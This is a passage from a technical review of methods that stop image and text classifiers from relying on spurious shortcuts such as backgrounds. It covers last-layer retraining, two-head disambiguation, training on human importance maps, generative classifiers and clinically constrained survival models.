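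| Sentence pairs | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The sentence-pair result comes closest to changing the rule without lowering performance, since the average fell by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.9 to 4.9 points on the other tasks. A perfect bird recogniser could ignore the background without losing accuracy, but this network sometimes misidentifies the bird, and a matching background then helps. Some of its reliance on the background was therefore useful for the task as posed.

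The networks in these tests had been pretrained on ImageNet or on large bodies of text, which may have supplied the intended features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit above a second image, much like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got 0% on mismatched pictures. If the second image showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could still use it to classify the pictures well. If it showed a car or truck, the new layer worked well only when the digit was wrong in 1% or 5% of the training pictures. A network can thus represent a cue that it doesn't use in its answers, unless the cue is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the shortcut never fails in the training data.

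Retraining only the last layer can't add features the network hasn't learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on ImageNet photographs repainted to remove texture cues, the network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave a shape bias of 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports tests, including some on medical data, in which the method can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading correlations.

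### Training two rules and choosing between them

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from training data in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would be perfect. Their method trains both, using a network with a shared body and two last layers, called heads:

1. Train each head to label the training images correctly.
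2. At the same time, run both heads on unlabelled images from the setting where the model will work, which include cows on sand. Penalise the heads if the answer of one helps to predict the answer of the other.
3. Obtain the correct labels of a few images on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that does better.

The penalty is the mutual information between the two answers $a$ and $b$,

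$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Suppose the unlabelled images show both animals on both backgrounds equally often. An animal rule and a background rule then produce each of the four pairs of answers a quarter of the time, so $I$ is 0. Two copies of the animal rule have an $I$ of 1 bit, and so do the animal rule and its opposite, which disagree about every image but use the same cue. This is why Lee and colleagues penalise dependence instead of rewarding disagreement.

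The last step needs few labels because it only chooses between two heads. By the paper's formula, labelling 36 randomly chosen images is enough to identify the better head with 95% probability if the heads' error rates differ by 50 percentage points. Choosing the images on which the heads disagree most usually reduces the number of labels needed.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds after removing all 240 exceptions from the training set. With 16 extra labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training. That baseline is unusually low, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 38.4% from ordinary training on similar data. Training two separate networks and picking the better one gave 36.0%, so changing the random seed wasn't enough to produce a good bird classifier. Adding the penalty did produce one, even though the method's heads had to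 fit the same training labels, which is strong evidence that more than one rule fits those labels.

The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had reported in 2020 that many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung include the drain used to treat it. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and hardly changed for those with one (0.904 and 0.902).

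The method needs unlabelled images in which the cues predict different labels. If every cow in them also stood on grass, the animal and background heads would always agree, and the penalty would favour some other pair of rules. The method also needs enough heads. Lee and colleagues made collages of four pictures in which each picture alone predicted the label perfectly. The hardest picture to use was a small photograph. The best of two heads classified by that photograph with 51.5% accuracy, and the best of four with 53.4%. Guessing would score 50%, and a classifier trained to use the photograph reached 68.7%.

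### Training on human importance maps

People can also show a network which parts of an image they consider important. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the maps from the game ClickMe for this. Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\rVert.$$

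Here $\phi$ is the human map, and $g$ is the network's map of influential pixels. $P_i$ shrinks a map to one of several resolutions, so that the comparison covers both broad regions and fine detail. The function $z$ rescales a map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the parts above the mean. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match matters. (The full loss also penalises large weights.)

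Fel and colleagues measured alignment as the correlation between a network's maps and people's, divided by the correlation between two groups of people. Among 84 existing networks, the highest alignment was 38%, and the most accurate network reached only 22%. With the extra term, a vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. EfficientNetB0, a convolutional network, gained a lot of alignment but very little accuracy.

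These accuracy gains might come from the training recipe rather than the extra term. As a control, Fel and colleagues trained two of their convolutional networks by the same recipe without the extra term, and both only matched their published accuracy. They don't describe a similar check for the vision transformer.

The extra term also rewards higher alignment, so higher alignment is weak evidence that the network uses the highlighted parts as people do. A separate experiment gives better evidence. In it, 199 people saw images that revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels and said whether each contained an animal. As more pixels appeared, accuracy rose in a more humanlike way for the vision transformer trained with human maps than for the ordinary version, although nothing in the loss required this.

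The results show that a network can match people better without losing accuracy. Fel and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and left other possible benefits to later work, so we can't tell from these results whether the network would also cope better with a distribution shift.

### Modelling how each class looks

Ordinary classifiers estimate $p(y \mid x)$ directly. Generative classifiers estimate $p(x \mid y)$, how likely the image is given the label, and apply Bayes' rule:

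$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

Since $p(x)$ is the same for every label, the classifier picks the label with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Earlier experiments compared the behavior of such classifiers with that of people. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether these classifiers avoid relying on shortcuts.

The image classifiers are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture when given its label. To classify a new picture, they add random noise to it, estimate that noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. The text classifiers put each possible label at the start of a comment and choose the one that makes the words that follow most probable.

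They argue that once an ordinary classifier has learned a shortcut, such as using the background, it soon gets most examples right with high confidence. Its loss on those examples is then close to zero, so training on them does little to make it learn about the bird. A generative model still has to account for every part of the image. In their measurements on text, the gradient from typical examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

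The next table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" accuracy is measured on the group with the lowest accuracy for birds, celebrities and comments, on new hospitals for tissue, and on the region with the lowest accuracy in later years for satellite images.

| Data | Ordinary, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
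| Celebrities (blond hair) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Lymph node tissue | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifts without any information about the misleading cue. The ordinary classifiers here had no pretraining, which is why their Waterbirds score is far below the 74.9% in the last-layer experiments. For the same reason, the 79.4% can't be compared with Kirichenko and colleagues' 92.9%.

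The gain on the celebrity photographs in the table didn't require a generative model. Sampling blond and non-blond people equally often during training gave an ordinary classifier 68.9% on the worst group, almost the same as the generative model's 69.4%. On Waterbirds, part of the generative model's advantage came from a pretrained component that compresses the images. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple compression fitted to the training data, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above 32.2%. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size doesn't explain the difference.

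The comments provide the closest comparison because Li and colleagues used the same architecture for both methods. Ordinary training gave 91.4% accuracy on average and 35.7% on the worst group, while generative training gave 79.8% and 61.4%. Training the ordinary classifier to predict the text as well made almost no difference, so the change came from modelling the text separately for each label. But average accuracy fell by 11.6 points, so the two rules didn't score equally. If most comments are harmless, a classifier that just called more of them toxic could also lose average accuracy while doing better on a neglected group of toxic comments.

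In a simple simulation, Li and colleagues found that two classifiers with similar in-distribution accuracy had learned different rules. They compared logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. In the data, the intended cue averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut has the right sign 90% of the time, and another 1,024 columns contain only noise. Logistic regression gave the shortcut considerable weight until it had thousands of examples, whereas the generative classifier gave it almost none after 16 examples.

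The generative rule gives the intended cue much more weight than the shortcut because the intended cue varies so little within a class. If the cues are unrelated within each class, the weight on a cue is the difference between its two class means divided by its variance within a class. For the intended cue, that is $2/0.0225 \approx 89$. A shortcut with values of +1 and −1 has class means of 0.8 and −0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$.

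However, the intended cue's weight falls to 5.6 when the standard deviation is 0.6, and the rule then gets about 37% of the exceptions wrong even with unlimited data. In the simulation, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression at this setting, both in-distribution and on exceptions. Li and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. They also say that generative classifiers currently require too much computation to be practical. Classifying a single image with two possible labels takes 200 runs of the network.

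### Constraining a cancer model with clinicians' expectations

A clear example of two rules with the same score comes from medical records. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted which of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years after treatment. Their model added up the outputs of many decision trees to make each prediction.

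Doctors expect a more advanced cancer to lower a patient's chance of survival, all else being equal. But even after the model had trained on more than 68,000 patients, its predicted survival rose and fell irregularly as the stage of the tumour increased.

Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how each characteristic should affect survival. After further discussion with one clinician, they chose nine characteristics that should only lower survival as they increase, including age, other illnesses and several measures of the cancer's severity. They then retrained the model with a constraint that prevented predicted survival from rising as any of these nine increased.

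The area under the ROC curve was 0.77 with and without the constraints. To see whether this depended on the amount of data, the researchers trained both versions on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two models performed about equally with larger samples. The models' predictions for individual patients became more similar as the samples grew, but still differed at the largest sizes.

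The irregular patterns were therefore unnecessary for the score. The study doesn't show that the constrained model is more reliable, because the test patients came from the same database as the training patients. The clinicians' expectations could also be wrong for some patient groups, and a constraint would then hide a real pattern. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that large amounts of data can reveal things that clinical experience misses.

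### Which rule is intended, and which shortcuts remain

Each of these methods requires a basis for choosing one rule over another. For the last-layer method, someone has to know that the background is misleading and sort the images by background. The two-head method postpones the choice until there are labels for the images on which the heads disagree. The prostate model required a survey, and the neural harmonizer required maps made from thousands of players' clicks.

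Generative classifiers don't need such input, but they work best when the intended cue is also the most consistent one. In the first COVID-19 collection, a classifier that prefers consistent cues would favour differences between the image sources over signs of disease in the lungs.

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, suppress cues that are easy to extract. A small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from an early layer of the main network. Training then changes the early layers until the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability, which erases the cues it was using. The later layers are left to find harder cues. They report gains on nearly all their benchmarks, including a relative gain of 3.2% on photographs of human activities with unfamiliar backgrounds. They concede that a simple cue may be the best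 one, so they use errors on validation images to decide how much to suppress, but this doesn't help if the shortcut also works on those images.

Removing one shortcut can also lead a network to rely on another. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the matched cues, their networks relied mainly on scale. The same could happen in last-layer retraining. Suppose photographers' watermarks appear mostly on pictures of waterbirds, including those in the balanced set. Balancing the backgrounds leaves the watermark predictive, and the new last layer may give it some of the weight that the background had. Accuracy could then rise in all four groups of bird and background, and nobody would notice the new shortcut until the watermarks disappeared.

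The benefit of an intervention can be narrow. In Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, retraining a network's last layer on images with random backgrounds made it considerably better at recognising objects against new backgrounds. The network improved only slightly on artistic renderings of the same kinds of object, where the background is not the main difference.
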